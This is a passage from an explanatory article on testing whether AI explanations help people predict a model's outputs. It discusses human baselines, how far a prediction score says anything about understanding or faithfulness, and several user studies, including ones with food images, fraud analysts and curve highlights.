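None of this shows whether people would make the same predictions. To find out, the experimenter needs people to answer a random sample of the same questions, under the same rules and with the same information, both with and without explanations. At least two people should answer each question, because 60% agreement between a model and a person is poor if people agree with one another 90% of the time, but good if they agree only 60% of the time. At an agreement rate of 60%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way with 100 questions and about five with 400.

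The experimenter should compare the language model's gain from explanations with people's gain, as well as comparing their individual predictions. Two predictors can agree on most questions and still differ in whether explanations help them, because the gain depends on the minority of questions where an explanation changes the answer. If a language model gains 15 points from an explanation and people gain two, explanations written for people should be judged by the two-point gain.

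## What a good score says about understanding

Suppose that explanations raise people's accuracy on a balanced counterfactual test from 60% to 75%, and a comparison group rules out practice as the cause. This result shows that the explanations helped these people predict the model's outputs on inputs like those in the test. Researchers usually want to claim more, for example that people now understand the model, that the explanations describe it faithfully, or that people will make better decisions with it. Papers on simulation tests disagree about how much of this follows from the score.

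### Three readings of the same result

Hase and Bansal link prediction most closely to understanding. They value simulatability because "it indicates that a person understands why a model produces the outputs it does", and they use "interpretable" to mean "simulatable".

Mayne and colleagues use the score to judge the explanation rather than the reader. They hold that people who read a faithful explanation should become better at predicting the model's answers to similar inputs. They treat a language model's explanation of its own answer as a simple model written in words, like the one LIME fits around a single input, so people can judge it by how well it helps them predict the model's answers. An explanation with a normalised gain of 1 counts as perfectly faithful.

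Even if faithful explanations improve prediction, an explanation that improves prediction isn't necessarily faithful. The explanation "The model declines tenants" would help people predict the toy loan model's decisions on ordinary applicants, although the model ignores home ownership. Mayne and colleagues accept that a gain in prediction alone doesn't confirm that an explanation contains the model's real criteria, so they also tried substituting other models' explanations, which gave most of the same benefit.

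Hong and Roth make the most limited claim. They conclude that a model's explanations can help users understand how it behaves, but they don't claim that the explanations describe its internal process. They write that explanations can improve simulatability while being "post-hoc or persuasive rather than diagnostic".

### Definition or evidence

Someone can predict a model well and still misunderstand it, so accuracy on a simulation test doesn't define interpretability. Ann, for example, predicts loan decisions from home ownership. She scores 90% on ordinary applicants but does poorly when the experimenter gives her edited ones. If accuracy defined interpretability, she would have understood the model during the first test and stopped understanding it during the second. It is more natural to say that she misunderstood the model all along and that the first test didn't detect this.

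The test can still define simulatability, as long as the researcher specifies the inputs. Sometimes simulatability on those inputs is enough. For example, a bank employee who has to estimate how many applications the model will approve next month can use Ann's rule, at least until the mix of applicants changes.

For understanding, a score is evidence, and its strength depends on how often people without understanding pass. Suppose that half the participants understand the model, that 80% of those who understand it pass the test, and that 40% of the others pass too. Then the chance that someone who passed understands the model is:

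> (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

If only 10% of people who don't understand the model pass, the chance that someone who passes does understand it rises to 0.89. Balanced flips and unusual combinations of features help by lowering that pass rate. In the first version of the test, there would still be a 25% chance that a person who failed understood the model.

Baer and colleagues take a similar position in their study of highlighted curves. They treat understanding as a set of abilities, such as the ability to predict and the ability to describe the rule. Each counts as evidence of understanding, but none captures all of it.

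### Right predictions from a wrong idea

A predictor can score well without understanding the model. For example, it can solve the task itself and give the true answer, as language models often seem to do, or it can memorise a rule that happens to match the model's outputs on the test inputs.

Baer and colleagues checked for this directly. Each of their curves was a random wiggle with a peak added for class A or a valley added for class B. The highlight marked where the added piece was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. After the test, they asked all 200 participants what pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders sorted the answers and agreed on 86.5% of them before discussion.

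| Overlap between highlight and decisive stretch | Average accuracy | Named the peaks and valleys | Named something else | Named no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Even with exact highlights, only 14 of 51 people named the right feature. Others named a trend, the amount of variation or the position of the highlight. Some who named the wrong feature had still predicted accurately. This may be because a peak also makes the curve climb and raises its average height, so a person looking for either would often predict correctly.

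Some of these people may have recognised the peaks but lacked the words for them, since people can often do things that they describe badly. The coding was also strict. A participant with a misplaced highlight could describe accurately what it covered and still count as wrong. The mismatch shows that people can score well with a mistaken account of the model, but not that their predictions were luck. An experimenter can detect such mistakes by adding one open question at the end.

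### Understanding a model and predicting it badly

A programmer who writes a chess program knows exactly how it picks a move. It looks several moves ahead, scores each position by the pieces left on the board and chooses the best line. The programmer still can't predict its move in a real game, because the program examines millions of positions. But the programmer could find a fault in the program, or say what to change to make it protect its queen more carefully.

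Under Lipton's definition, such a program is not simulatable, because nobody can step through its calculations in reasonable time. Slack and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the number of operations rises, which shows the same limit on a small scale. "Simulatability" is therefore a more sensible name than "understanding" for what the test measures.

Experimenters can reduce the arithmetic by asking questions that depend on the idea behind the model. For example, "Would a higher income make approval more likely?" takes no calculation, while "What probability of approval does the model give?" may take a lot. This is better than giving people a calculator, which would also help, because with enough computing power they could run the model itself and everyone would score 100%.

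Random variation in a model's answers between runs also limits how accurately anyone can predict them. Mayne and colleagues' estimate of this limit for Qwen 3 32B corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%. Baer and colleagues warn that the random wiggle in some of their curves could hide the peak or valley, so even a person who applied the rule perfectly might not reach 100%.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

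In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from a prediction task carry over to real decisions. They showed people 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time.

Each person saw two kinds of explanation from the AI, one in each half of the session. The first kind showed four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar, and the second listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. An explanation could reveal the AI's mistake, for example by listing avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

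In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the photograph, the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendation and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction experiment** | | |
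| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation contained errors | 40% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Decision experiment** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted it more when its explanations showed similar plates, and 62% preferred those explanations. People who made their own decisions trusted it more when its explanations listed ingredients, and 63% preferred those. Showing similar plates helped people reject the AI's mistakes much more effectively (p = .01), but this advantage did not appear in the prediction scores.

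Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. A person asked to predict the AI has to study the explanation, while someone deciding about a plate of food can glance at the recommendation and accept it. An interview study fits this account: 11 people made their own decisions but had to think aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, like the people in the prediction experiment. Buçinca and colleagues also repeated both online experiments with almost the same setup and found the same main effects.

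The reversal was in trust and preference, though, not in accuracy. Prediction accuracy was the same for both kinds of explanation, and overall decision accuracy didn't differ significantly. Weighting the table's figures by how often the AI was right gives about 74% for the similar plates and 73% for the ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast in performance was less pronounced.

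The prediction experiment was also a poor simulation test by the standards of Hase and Bansal. People could see the true fat content and the AI was right 75% of the time, so always predicting that the AI would be right would have scored 75%, compared with the participants' 64%. There was no round without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either kind helped people predict the AI's answers. A test with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs might have shown a difference between the two kinds. The study is good evidence that one badly balanced prediction task missed a difference that mattered for decisions, but weaker evidence that all simulation tests would.

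### Fraud analysts and paper matching

Results from practical tasks give more reason for caution. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study with analysts who check online purchases for fraud. The analysts saw the model's score, with or without an explanation from LIME, SHAP (another method of computing feature weights) or a method for explaining decision trees. None of the explanations improved their decisions.

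LIME showed the clearest benefit for tabular data in Hase and Bansal's experiment. The two findings are compatible because the tasks require different knowledge. An explanation may help an analyst predict how the model would score another purchase, but the analyst needs to know whether this purchase is fraudulent and whether the model is wrong about it.

Chen and Talwalkar's other example is a simplified version of choosing reviewers for scientific papers. Standard explanations made participants more confident but made their choices significantly worse. Highlighting similar passages in a paper and a reviewer's work led to better choices than either the model's score alone or the standard explanations, even though the highlights didn't explain the model. Baer and colleagues call prediction a "minimal requirement" for explanations that are supposed to improve decisions, and this example shows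 that the requirement can't extend to every decision aid.

Neither study measured simulation accuracy, so they can't show how closely it tracks good decisions. That would take many explanation methods, each with a simulation score and a decision score from comparable people. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) comes closer by running several tests in one study of explanations written by language models. It has a forward test, a counterfactual test and a test of whether the judge relies less on the model when the inputs are unlike the model's training data. It also uses placebo text as a control, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having more to read. The study treats these tests as measuring different aspects of usefulness, so an explanation could do well on one and badly on another.

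*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate language model on each kind of explanation and uses its simulation accuracy to estimate how useful the explanation is to people. To justify this, it cites an established correlation between simulatability and people's judgments of usefulness. But those judgments are a weak standard, since people's ratings often don't match their performance. In Hong and Roth's study, language models also gained far more from explanations than people did.

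### The case against current tests of self-explanations

In *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), an opinion paper without experiments, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that researchers lack suitable tests for whether a language model's explanation of its own answer is faithful. They consider such explanations highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable, meaning that the explanations could help people make informed decisions.

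They doubt the explanations' faithfulness partly because a model produces an explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Mayne and colleagues' results are some evidence against the claim about access, because models' own explanations had a small advantage even in the Gemma 3 family, whose models have no separate reasoning to draw on. *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage, so it is unclear whether models have this access.

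They object to tests that alter an input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. They exclude simulatability because they say it is based on faithfulness and plausibility, but some of their objections also apply to simulation tests.

A model can answer the same question differently on two runs, which can limit the best achievable score on a simulation test. Researchers can account for this by estimating that limit, as Mayne and colleagues did for two models. In both, randomness explained only part of the shortfall from a perfect score.

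Models can also react to tiny changes in wording, such as a missing comma. If the loan model were a language model and removing a comma changed its decision, an explanation about income would fail to predict the change. That failure matters to someone who needs to know what the model will do, but it is little evidence about whether income was the reason for the original decision. Experimenters can separate sensitivity to wording from errors in the explanation by including edits that keep the meaning the same. If 10% of those edits flip the output, some of the flips in the main test probably have nothing to do with the content of the edit.

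Simulation tests don't have to delete anything from the input, so they can avoid two problems with other tests of explanations. Many of those tests delete the words that an explanation mentions and assume that each word contributes independently. After the deletion, a model may answer from what it learned in training, or refuse because the text has become strange. Simulation tests can also change several facts at once to test how those facts combine. Artificial inputs are still a concern for Hong and Roth's generated questions, but not for the records of real people that Mayne and colleagues used.

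Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to test whether explanations improve decisions. They suggest comparing people with and without explanations on accuracy, workload, time and the number of harmful overrides. This would measure the effect on decisions directly, whereas a simulation score gives only indirect evidence of it. The difficulty is that, in their view, nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so actionability depends on faithfulness, which they think current tests can't establish.

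Their solution is to treat an explanation as an argument for a person to check. A model could list the clinical evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the doctor would judge that evidence on its merits. This approach works when the doctor can check the argument. But a doctor deciding whether to trust the model with the next hundred patients needs to know how it will behave, which is what a simulation test is designed to measure.

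### What to report with a score

Readers can interpret a simulation score only if they know how the experimenter obtained it. The table shows what to report, using an invented study of a loan model as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Counterfactual test. The experimenter supplied the edits, the explanation of the original decision stayed on the screen, and participants had to answer every question. |
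| Inputs | 32 pairs of real applicants who differed in one or two facts. The decision differed in half of the pairs. The model gave the same decision on 97% of repeated runs. |
| Predictor | 120 loan officers without calculators, none of whom had used the model before. |
| Baseline | Everyone took a pre-test. Half then saw explanations, and half repeated the test without them. Copying the original decision, or giving the correct one, would score 50%. |
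| Claim | The explanations raised accuracy by six points more than repetition did (95% interval: two to ten points) for loan officers and edits of this kind. |

These results would support the claim that the explanations help loan officers predict the model. To say that the explanations also reveal something specific to this model, the experimenter would have to show that they work better than plausible explanations from another source. To say that the officers understand the model, the experimenter would need to test them on unfamiliar combinations of facts, without the explanations, and ask them to describe the rule. Showing that the explanations improve lending would require a study in which the officers decide on loans and the researchers check how many borrowers repay.
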